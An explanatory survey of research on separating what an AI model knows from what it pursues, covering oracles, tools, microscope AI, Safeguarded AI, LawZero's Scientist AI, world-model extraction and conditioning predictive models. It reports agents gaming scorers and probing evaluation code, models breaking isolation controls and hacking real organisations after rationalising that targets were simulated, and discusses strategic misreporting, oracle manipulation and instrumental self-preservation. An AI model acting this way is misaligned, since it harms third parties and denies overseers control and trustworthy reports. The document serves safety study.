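# Separating what an AI model knows from what it pursues

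## Knowledge, goals and the reasons to separate them

In AI safety research, separating knowledge from goals means trying to get what a capable AI system has learned about the world without creating a system that pursues its own aims. Users usually want the knowledge, such as a forecast, a diagnosis or a judgement on whether a design will hold up. Much of the worry about powerful systems concerns their goals. The idea goes back to proposals for AI "oracles", machines confined to answering questions. The two research programmes that now pursue it most directly are the one at LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's institute, and the work on eliciting latent knowledge that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) began in 2021.

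Words such as "know" and "want" are shorthand here and imply nothing about consciousness. Bengio uses them in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* to describe observable conduct. On this account, trial-and-error training makes a system act as though it seeks what earned it reward, and that is enough to make its behaviour partly predictable.

### Two parts of one decision

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, keeps the two things apart by definition. It scores each available action *a* by its expected utility:

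EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome), summed over the possible outcomes

P is the probability of each outcome if the agent takes a given action, and it represents what the agent knows. U measures how much the agent favours each outcome, and it represents what the agent pursues. A rational agent multiplies P by U for each outcome, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total.

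Suppose a company must decide whether to install a software update tonight or wait a week. Installing it carries a small risk of bringing the service down, and waiting carries a larger one because of an existing bug. The owner values a working service at 100 and a failed one at 0. A saboteur has the same information but the opposite preferences.

| Action | P(service works) | P(service fails) | EU for the owner | EU for the saboteur |
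|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install tonight | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95 | 5 |
| Wait a week | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80 | 20 |

The owner and the saboteur agree on every probability, but the owner installs while the saboteur waits. The saboteur's forecasts are as good as the owner's and would be just as useful to the owner if the owner could access them.

Asking a system for its P is not enough to learn it, because answering is also an action. A system that chooses its answers by their effects will report its P only when doing so serves its U. If the saboteur truthfully puts the risk of tonight's update at 5%, the owner installs it and the saboteur's expected utility is 5. If the saboteur says 40%, the owner waits and the saboteur's expected utility rises to 20.

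### Why behaviour cannot tell them apart

An observer may not be able to work out P and U just by watching what a system does. A person who leaves home with an umbrella may think rain is likely and mind getting wet a little, or think it unlikely and mind a great deal. Suppose she carries the umbrella whenever the chance of rain, multiplied by how much she dislikes getting wet, exceeds the nuisance of carrying it. A chance of 0.8 and a dislike of 2.5 give 2, as do a chance of 0.1 and a dislike of 20. Two people with these numbers will make the same choice about any umbrella, light or heavy. An observer could tell them apart by offering them a bet on the weather, but only by assuming that both value money alike and bet sensibly.

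This difficulty extends well beyond the umbrella example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent slightly differently, into a reward function and a "planner". The reward function specifies what the agent wants. The planner turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes, including false beliefs. They show that even if an observer knew exactly what the agent would do in every situation, any reward function would be compatible with that behaviour. Their one-line proof pairs an arbitrary reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour.

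Such a planner seems contrived, but choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably lead to a believable one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, which sets a minimum length. Several absurd explanations are close to that minimum. In one, the agent wants nothing and acts by fixed habit. In another, it is a flawless maximiser whose only reward is for doing precisely what it does. A believable account is longer because it must specify which biases the person has and how strong each one is. Reversing the sign of both parts of that account makes the person want the opposite of everything and plan perfectly badly, but it leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

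The claim that the believable account is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, and the results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. The sign reversal requires only that a minus sign adds little to a program's length. It is also the more damaging result, because an observer who gets the sign wrong will work against the person they are trying to help.

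People nonetheless infer one another's wishes every day and often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions could not have come from observation alone. Applying them to a neural network is risky because it may not err in the ways humans do. But researchers can control an AI model's training and inspect its computation, which they can't do with people.

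### How present training mixes the two

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers adjust the same numbers in two stages, and each stage affects both the model's knowledge (P) and its goals (U), which have no separate stores.

In pretraining, the network learns to predict how human-written text continues. Doing this well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, points out that because people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, the network also learns the patterns by which they pursue their goals. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), when a prompt evokes a certain kind of person, the model infers what that person would want and generates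 the words they would use to pursue it, even if the prompt never mentions the goal.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers score the model's outputs and adjust the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio distinguishes three uses: training the model to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, training it to complete tasks with software tools, and rewarding behaviour that human raters approve of. If the score depends only on whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, training selects largely for competence. But scoring an output by how it changed a computer system or a rater's opinion selects for outputs that bring about such changes.

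*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the product of these pressures "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in the model's statements. Its claim that implicit agency is the root cause of misaligned behaviour is a hypothesis. One observation in its favour is "peer preservation", in which models break safety rules to protect other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) notes that this does nothing for the user's goal and suggests that imitation of human drives could explain it. The explanation fits, but one behaviour is weak evidence for a theory of where goals come from.

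Rewarding exactly the right thing does not guarantee the intended behavior either. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a video-game agent only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The usual interpretation is that the agent had learned the goal of reaching the end, but a fixed belief that coins are found there would have produced the same behavior.

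### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals in 2026

The same ambiguity comes up when investigators ask why a deployed model did harm. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) study AI agents in simulated workplaces. For each harmful act, they ask whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and went ahead. The two cases call for different safeguards. To tell them apart, they look at the alternatives the model had, how small changes to the scenario alter its behaviour, and its written reasoning. They treat that reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what produced the act.

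Two sets of real incidents from 2026 show how hard the judgement can be. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns its Claude models, which it had set to hacking exercises against fictional companies. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models differed once signs appeared that the targets were real:

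- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four separate runs. In all four its reasoning eventually recognised the system as real, and in none did it stop for that reason. In two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that on the real internet its plan would be "NOT okay". It then argued itself back to the belief that everything was simulated, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026, and went on.
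- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and ended the attack.

Anthropic at first placed the fault mainly in P. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, only models doing an assigned task under a false belief. By September, after searching about 481 million transcripts and finding a fourth case, the company was naming two faults in the models themselves. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, it defines "recklessness" as a tendency to keep working at a task even when doing so could cause harm, and "biased reasoning" as reading the evidence selectively, in ways that justify the action.

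Biased reasoning does not fit the expected-utility formula, in which P depends only on the evidence and not on U. In the Mythos 5 case, the model seems to have favoured the conclusion that let it continue the task. If so, giving it the correct fact would not have fully solved the problem, because the same bias would affect how it interpreted the next piece of evidence. However, these are a handful of uncontrolled cases, and what each model believed is inferred largely from what it wrote.

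In July 2026, during OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, its models got around controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies attempts to cheat on the tests as a primary cause. During an earlier training run, agents had probed for hidden files and evaluation code increasingly often, and training had reinforced the habit. An outside inquiry by the evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research found that the agents had a general method of cheating within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

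Here the goal looks wrong, because the agents were pursuing acceptance by the scorer instead of a solution to the problem. Many also held a false belief. They already had the correct answer but kept going because they thought the scorer also checked how they had found it. It did not, so the intrusion gained them no points. Ignorance of the rules explains less of the behaviour. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, then continued, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution."

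### What separation would buy

The oldest argument for separation concerns subgoals. Suppose an agent will reach its goal with probability 0.9 if it keeps running and 0.1 if its operators switch it off. Staying on is then worth 0.8 times the value of the goal, whatever the goal is. The same reasoning favours acquiring resources and control. Researchers call these instrumental goals and expect capable goal-seekers in general to have them, including those with harmless-sounding aims. However, the argument assumes that the agent can foresee the shutdown and act to prevent it. Much of the evidence for self-preservation in current models also comes from scenarios that researchers built to provoke it.

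One alternative to separation is to keep the agent and add safety to its goals. Bengio and colleagues (2025) grant that a perfectly specified safety goal would remove most of this danger, but they doubt that anyone can write one, and they expect a stronger optimiser to find any gap that remains. Much of the disagreement over whether separation is necessary is about whether such a goal can be written.

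A more familiar problem is flattery. Training on human approval often rewards a model more for telling people what they want to hear than for telling them the truth. The model's P in the formula may be accurate while its answer serves something other than truth. More knowledge does not fix this, and it may make the model better at flattery.

The proponents instead want an adviser with no stake in the outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict where an apple will fall but involve no preference about whether it hits someone. Such a system could estimate whether a drug will work, or whether another AI system's proposed action will cause harm. It could still be wrong for lack of data, and a malicious user could misuse its accurate answers. The formal safety argument in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues covers neither problem.

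### Agency and its three pillars

Removing the goals requires some account of what makes a system an agent. LawZero treats agency as a matter of degree resting on three pillars:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier scored only on the probability it gave to the correct label has no such preference, but one trained with double weight on a single label does.
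- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and to reason with it.

These three pillars map fairly well onto the formula. Affordances fix the list of possible actions, goal-directedness is a U that varies between outcomes, and intelligence covers the quality of P and of the search for a good action. LawZero wants to keep intelligence and limit the other two. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which set out the same pillars, claimed that the dangers of AI agents require all three. The later overview by Fornasiere and colleagues says, more cautiously, that removing any one of them substantially reduces the risk.

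Any system that anyone consults has some affordances, because its answers influence the people who read them. Keeping it from being an agent therefore depends mostly on limiting its goal-directedness, which is not always a fixed property of a model. According to LawZero, a network that only models the distribution of human text has no preference among outcomes. But ordinary program code around it can produce an agent by putting a goal in the prompt and carrying out whatever the model predicts an agent would do next.

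One broad approach, LawZero's, is to build a predictor without goals, called the Scientist AI, whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The other, ARC's, is to accept that a powerful model may have goals and extract what it knows anyway, by training something to report the model's internal information truthfully. Neither tries to infer beliefs and wants from behavior alone. ARC's approach can start from existing models, but if goals can distort beliefs, as they seem to have done in the Mythos 5 case, then a faithful report of what a model believes may still be biased. LawZero's approach avoids this problem only when developers train the predictor from scratch. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a short-term plan to fine-tune an existing frontier model to estimate risks, which means starting from a network that may already have picked up goals.

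## Where a design can separate knowledge from goals

To get a system's knowledge without its goals, designers can put a boundary around the whole system, so that only answers get out, or between parts that do different jobs. They can also leave the system whole and extract its knowledge afterwards. The choice determines which part people have to trust and how a goal might get back in.

### Restricting what comes out

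The oracle, the oldest of these designs, is an AI that can only answer questions, with its knowledge and goals confined together. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) found considerable challenges even in this design. In terms of LawZero's three pillars, confinement reduces the AI's affordances but leaves its goal-directedness unchanged. The saboteur from the software-update example could be confined this way and still put the risk of tonight's update at 40%.

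Even perfect confinement can therefore fail to make an oracle safe. A capable oracle might persuade its operators to give it more freedom. A more mundane problem can arise if designers reward it for the share of questions it answers correctly, because it then benefits when people ask easy ones. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, lists manipulating users into asking easy questions among the ways an oracle could go wrong. Another is changing the world to make it more predictable.

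In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky objected that an oracle of this kind is still an agent, only a boxed one, and proposed a "tool" instead. Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring options. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. The program holds the knowledge, while the driver sets the measure and makes the choice. Nothing in the program depends on whether the driver follows the route, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick the driver.

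Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the proposal left four parts unexplained: understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, finding good plans among far too many to check, and explaining the result. Goals can get back into the design through the need to explain the result.

Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer. No human can verify how the protein will fold, so the designers require that users understand the recommendation. The program now has to predict how each explanation would change the user's beliefs and choose among them by that effect. If the designers score it on the accuracy of the user's beliefs, a self-fulfilling forecast scores well. If they score it on outcomes instead, a false explanation that leads to a better outcome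 can score higher than a true one.

This reply is strong against a tool that tailors its explanations but much weaker against one with a fixed display. Google Maps, for instance, draws every route the same way and does not pick the drawing that will persuade. The drawback of a fixed display is that people may not understand it. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue's full reason for recommending a move was a search tree of billions of positions.

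Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether thinking itself requires goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reposts the tool argument for discussion, quotes an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky argued that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it must choose what to learn and pick one answer from a vast space of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague, since ordinary software does powerful optimisation without acting on the results. Language models partly support both views. Pretraining alone produces a network that can answer a great many questions, without anyone giving it a goal for gathering knowledge, but reinforcement learning on long reasoning rewards choosing useful steps.

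### Studying a network instead of consulting it

Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, favours a design in which people study what a network has learned and never rely on its answers. Evan Hubinger's November 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes this as building "microscopes not agents". His later survey, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), divides this design, microscope AI, into two steps. Researchers first train a network to predict a body of data, using inspection tools to verify that it is not doing any optimisation of its own. They then use the same tools to find out what it has learned, and people act on that knowledge.

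A network might predict heart disease from photographs of the eye better than any doctor can. A hospital using it as an oracle would ask it about each patient. Researchers using it as a microscope would look for the features it relies on, perhaps the width of certain blood vessels, and doctors would learn to check for them too. With the microscope approach, the network would affect care only through what people learned from it, and people would set the goals.

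Microscope AI makes manipulation harder, because no output is addressed to anyone. The design still depends on the inspection tools. If they miss optimisation inside the network, or give a false picture of what it has learned, people will confidently act on the error. It is also slow, because someone has to understand each piece of knowledge before anyone can use it. Hubinger counts performance among the biggest obstacles to the approach.

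### Dividing a system into parts

A designer can also build the knowledge and the choice of action as separate components. One example is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the British research agency ARIA launched in 2024 under David Dalrymple. Its design has an explicit mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a written specification of what must not happen, a planner and a verifier. The planner may be a powerful AI system that nobody trusts, so it must prove that its plan meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier, a much simpler program, checks the proof before anyone uses the plan.

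Suppose the planner schedules power stations for a national grid, and the specification limits the chance of a blackout to one in a million a year. The planner can choose only schedules proven to meet this limit, whatever its goals. But the proof covers only a model of the grid. If the model omits how electricity traders react to prices, a schedule can pass and still cause a blackout, and a planner with a bad goal could look for such omissions.

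The world model is also the hardest component to supply. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), safety proposals that rely on a world model face a major impediment because agents that learn by trial and error may improve faster than anyone can build accurate models of complex environments. AI systems already make successful predictions in fields where scientists have no accurate model.

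LawZero's Scientist AI keeps the division but lets a neural network learn the knowledge. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a world model that generates theories to explain the data, together with an inference machine that answers questions. Fornasiere and colleagues now divide the system into an "estimator", which gives the probability that a statement is true, and a "generator", which proposes hypotheses, arguments and explanations. The generator sends statements to the estimator and receives probabilities back, and its output has no effect unless the estimator approves it. The knowledge is mainly in the estimator, and the generator states parts of it as causal claims that people can read. Goals are supposed to come only from the people who ask the questions and write the surrounding code, which they can audit.

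Fornasiere and colleagues require only the estimator to be neutral. They accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them fairly. They draw on the theory of proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover. The comparison is loose, because a mathematical verifier can reject a proof with a gap, but an argument that a policy will cut carbon emissions can be sound at every step and still leave out the most important fact. A generator that tended to omit such facts could mislead even a neutral estimator.

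The argument that the estimator is neutral depends on how LawZero prepares the data and on keeping the effects of the estimator's answers out of its training. Even a neutral estimator could give users an agent's plan if they asked what an agent would do. LawZero therefore expects a public version to answer only factual questions and to refuse, for example, to say how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug.

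### Getting a world model out of an agent

The remaining option is to build an ordinary agent and extract its knowledge later. This assumes the agent has knowledge to extract. An agent trained by trial and error might have learned only which actions lead to reward, without learning how its surroundings work.

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that a sufficiently general agent must have a world model. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and actions, where the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and these probabilities never change. They define a world model as any approximation of these probabilities with a bounded error. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of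 subgoals in the longest one. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

Their method gives the agent either-or goals and watches its first move. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens on 70% of attempts, and it can always shut the door and try again. Researchers offer it two ways to succeed. It can turn left and then open the door at most *k* times in ten attempts, or turn right and then open it more than *k* times. A competent robot turns towards whichever is likelier:

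| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |

The switch between 6 and 7 means that about seven openings in ten is the typical result. The researchers have learned that the door opens roughly 70% of the time without asking the robot for a probability or looking inside it. Repeating this for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment, with an error of at most

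√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a true probability of 0.8 and a δ of 0.2, the error is at most 0.063 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. An agent that is good at longer tasks must therefore contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only goals one step ahead need not contain a model.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on increasingly long records of random movement. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

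Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything. For agents that randomise, δ must be below one half, because an agent could do half as well as the best by tossing a coin at every either-or choice, which would reveal nothing about what it knows. The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true state of the world and the agent can reach them by wandering at random for as long as it likes, sometimes without knowing it has succeeded. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

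This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot reveal what an agent wants, because Richens and colleagues choose the goal themselves and assume that the agent pursues it competently. An agent with a hidden goal of its own could choose its first moves to mislead them, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The method has two further limits that matter for safety. First, it recovers how the environment really behaves, but it recovers what the agent believes only if we also assume that the agent acts consistently with its beliefs. Second, its estimates can be poor for rare events. For an accident with a probability of 0.001, with δ at 0.2 and a depth of 101, the error can be as large as 0.005, which is five times the true probability. An agent can therefore be highly competent without having learned about the accidents that are most important to predict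 in a safety check.

### Why a world model need not contain an agent

The theorem implies that a general agent has a world model, but not that a system with a world model is a general agent. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems that involve the same three things: a world model, a goal and a policy (a rule for choosing actions). Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a world model and a policy. Richens and colleagues' method derives the world model from a policy and a goal.

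A world model alone does not determine a policy, as in the example of the owner and the saboteur. A sheet of paper listing all the probabilities for the sticky door would be a complete world model under the theorem's definition, but it would take no actions.

But a good world model is a large part of what an agent needs. A planner with an accurate model can work out effective actions for any well-defined objective without further experience of the environment. Anyone who has the model can turn it into an agent by adding a goal and a search procedure, so preventing this depends largely on controlling who has access to it.

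Whether a world model separates knowledge from goals also depends partly on what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the term still ambiguous. Some researchers use it for models that predict how an environment changes, others for video generators or learned simulators, and others for models that predict future observations and actions together. A model that predicts actions already contains something close to a policy, so it could become an agent without an added planner.

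A model of human society raises a similar problem, since people are agents. Hubinger's survey suggests that modelling an agent such as a human makes a system more likely to become agentic itself. STEM AI, one of the proposals it covers, is meant to avoid this by confining the system to science and engineering problems and keeping it from modelling people at all. Such a system could still be very valuable, for example in predicting how proteins fold. It could not help align other AI systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on knowing nothing about humans.

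### Choosing a boundary

| Design | Where the knowledge sits | Where the goals sit | What passes out | How goals can leak back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The confined system | The same system | Answers | Answers chosen for their effect on readers |
| Tool | The scoring program | The user | Options and predicted results | Persuasive explanations; code that executes the top option |
| Microscope AI | The trained network | The people studying it | Human understanding | Optimisation that inspection misses |
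| Safeguarded AI | An explicit world model | The specification and the planner | Plans with proofs | Plans that exploit gaps in the model or specification |
| Scientist AI | The estimator | Users and their code | Probabilities and explanations | Goals learned in training; code that acts on predictions |
| Extraction from an agent | The agent's network | The same network | Reports, or a recovered world model | Strategic reports; beliefs distorted by goals |

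Confinement is the easiest design to adopt, because operators can apply it to models they already have and combine it with any other design. A tool suits problems where checking an option is much easier than finding it, such as choosing a driving route. Microscope AI suits cases where people have time to learn from the model, and it leaves them with knowledge they can use without it.

Safeguarded AI is the only design here that offers a proof, and it fits engineered systems that people can already describe mathematically. The Scientist AI is meant for questions where nobody can write down such a description, including whether another AI system's next action will cause harm. Having a person review every action would be too slow, and the inspection that microscope AI requires would be slower still. The Scientist AI's weakness is that outsiders cannot confirm that its estimator is neutral by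 looking at the architecture, so they have to examine the training.

Extraction requires the least change from developers, because they can keep building agents. That is a major advantage if agents outcompete systems that only advise. The theorem also gives some reason to expect that there will be more knowledge to extract as agents get better at long tasks. But extraction and the oracle are the only designs that deliberately leave the goals in place, and people using extraction need a way to tell honest reports from lies that serve the agent's goals.

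## Asking a predictor of human text without getting an agent's answer

A language model that has only been pretrained is already close to a predictor without goals. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a simple program turns those probabilities into text by picking a word, adding it and repeating.

The essay *Simulators* (2022), by a writer known as Janus, argues that a model that predicts human text fits none of the older categories of AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in discussing the essay, lists these as agents, oracles, and genies, which carry out an order and then wait for the next. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters in its text "simulacra". The simulator is a rule for how a text continues, much as physics is a rule for how objects move. The same rule can continue a letter from an honest engineer or a swindler, and the goals belong to the characters.

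The network therefore supplies one P, while each character has its own U. If a prompt begins a memo by the saboteur from the software-update example, a good predictor will continue with the false figure of 40%. The predictor's own estimate of the risk helps it write a convincing memo but need not appear in it. Characters can also be ignorant. The best continuation of a medical textbook from 1950 includes that period's errors, even if the network has learned the corrections from later books. Getting knowledge out of a simulator therefore depends on choosing whose text it should predict.

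### Describing a situation and reading off the result

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues developed this idea into a research programme in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They assume that the network is a predictive model of the world, but grant that it might instead be a loose collection of rules of thumb or an agent pretending to predict. They then ask what people could safely do with it if they could not read what it internally represents as true.

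Their method is conditioning, in the sense the word has in probability theory:

1. The user writes down an observation that could have turned up in the training data, such as the title, author and date of a report.
2. The model infers which states of the world would most probably have produced that observation.
3. It predicts what else would appear in such a world, here the text of the report.

The second step is hard to control. Suppose the prompt mentions that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he went home to his family. A better-informed model would know that he grew up in the Bay Area, and might infer instead that there had been an earthquake.

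Hubinger and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, it wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present a full solution. The added words had changed what the model predicted the document would claim, but nobody could tell whether the model was now making its best attempt at a solution.

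Users can condition a predictor only on observations. Hubinger and colleagues compare the training data to the output of a camera, and a prompt can specify only what the camera shows. For example, users can ask what would follow if a newspaper announced a cure for a cancer, but not what would follow if the cure worked, because the announcement could also have appeared if the newspaper was wrong or someone deceived it.

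Adding observations to the prompt solves some of the smaller problems. A title that would suit a parody becomes more credible if the prompt also includes serious reviews from several days. Future dates are harder to handle. GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be fakes, which suggests that it treated text from the future as fiction. One remedy is to attach the true date and web address to every training document, so that a user can ask for a page from a particular site in 2030. Another problem is that a model that recognises its own writing in the prompt may predict what it would say next, and any continuation would then be correct.

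### When the likeliest author is an AI

A request for very good work raises a more serious problem. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, and almost certainly from a computer by 2022. Once AI systems write the best research papers, a good predictor will likewise infer that an exceptionally good paper came from an AI.

Suppose AI systems wrote 30% of the texts that could fit a prompt. A text is excellent with probability 0.1 if an AI wrote it and 0.01 if a human did. Excellent AI texts then make up 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 of all the candidates, and excellent human texts 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. By Bayes' rule,

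P(AI author | excellent) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.007) ≈ 0.81

Asking for excellence has raised the chance of an AI author from 30% to 81%. Other figures show what makes the problem better or worse:

| Case | Share of AI authors | P(meets request), AI | P(meets request), human | P(AI author), given that the text meets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 81% |
| Harder request | 30% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 98% |
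| Easy request | 30% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Fewer AI authors | 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Fewer AI authors, harder request | 1% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 50% |

An AI author does no harm if it is honest. But if the model infers that the most likely author is a misaligned AI, a faithful prediction is what that AI would write, which could include text meant to manipulate the reader. This can happen even if the predictor has no goals of its own and is less intelligent than the author it is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a predictor to a human researcher who tries hard to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should take.

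Such an AI doesn't have to exist or appear in the training data, as long as the model can infer that one might exist. GPT-3.5 ended an article on the future of AI by stating that "an AI writer" had written it, but named a human author when the question of authorship came at the start. This is only weak evidence of such inference, because fine-tuning may have taught the model to describe itself as an AI.

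### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to describe a world with few AI authors, for example by asking for a report dated next month instead of one from 2040. But people seldom solve a hard problem in a month, so this makes a human author less likely too. The last row of the table combines both effects. Even with AI authors down to 1%, the harder request brings their probability back to 50%.

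Users could also condition on news of a disaster that halts AI development, such as the destruction of the factories that make advanced chips. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. However, each unlikely detail makes deception a better explanation of the whole prompt. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a malign superintelligence already existing and faking whatever news the user specifies. If the real events have a probability of 1 in 10,000, fake news is ten times more likely. Adding more evidence of the disaster cannot help, because the same AI could fake that too.

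Training only on old text lowers this risk, since a model of the world in 2015 should assign a lower probability to a hidden superintelligence. But developers lose a great deal of data and all recent knowledge. They could instead train on everything and ask about an alternative past, but the prompt would then contradict the history in the model's training data, and the model might continue it as fiction.

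Developers might instead remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict an AI author. Any AI-written text that the filter misses is evidence that some authors are AIs. The filter also leaves in text by humans who repeat what an AI has persuaded them of.

Another option is to accept that the predicted author may be an AI and describe a world in which developers built such AIs safely. To write that prompt, the user needs a good idea of how to build a safe AI. Hubinger and colleagues think this works better as a backstop than as the main plan.

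Smaller requests are the most practical remedy. A user can divide a large problem into pieces that a person could plausibly finish soon, and run the model on each separately. The pieces cannot build on one another, because a prompt containing a year's research that appeared overnight would suggest an AI author. More runs also raise the risk that the model will imitate a malign AI at least once. If each run has an independent 1% chance of doing so, a hundred runs will produce one such text on average.

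The simplest approach is to ask only for what a human would be likely to write. This gives up whatever the model knows beyond human experts, and the loss grows as models improve. Machine-checkable proofs, as in Safeguarded AI, avoid some of this loss, but most questions can't be answered with a proof.

Hubinger and colleagues called conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models. They also saw that it is circular without a remedy, because predicting the future is safe if the AI systems in that future are aligned, but in that case the predictions are less needed.

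### Is a fine-tuned model still a predictor?

Most people use assistants, which are predictors that developers have trained further on conversations and tasks. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this further training leaves much of the predictor intact. In their account, pretraining teaches the network to play many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each example in that later training is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply.

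The account explains some odd experimental results. When researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code that users had asked for in good faith, it also began to express a desire to harm people. When the training prompts requested insecure code, the model learned to write it without becoming broadly hostile. A character who adds flaws unasked is probably malicious, but supplying them on request may just be obedience. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text describing an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German. The model answered in German when told that it was Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

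Studies of the networks' internals support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that controlled how much the model misbehaved after this sort of narrow training. It also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters and was already present before the assistant training. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make them look more important than they are.

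The account leaves open whether the Assistant's goals are the only ones. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views:

- On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral engine, and any goals belong to the characters it runs.
- On the "router" view, training adds a simple mechanism for choosing characters. If developers reward long conversations, it might learn to switch to whichever character keeps the user talking, even if no character has that aim.
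- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them.

Outside the chat format, fine-tuned models mostly continue text as pretrained models do, which is evidence against the shoggoth view. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file.

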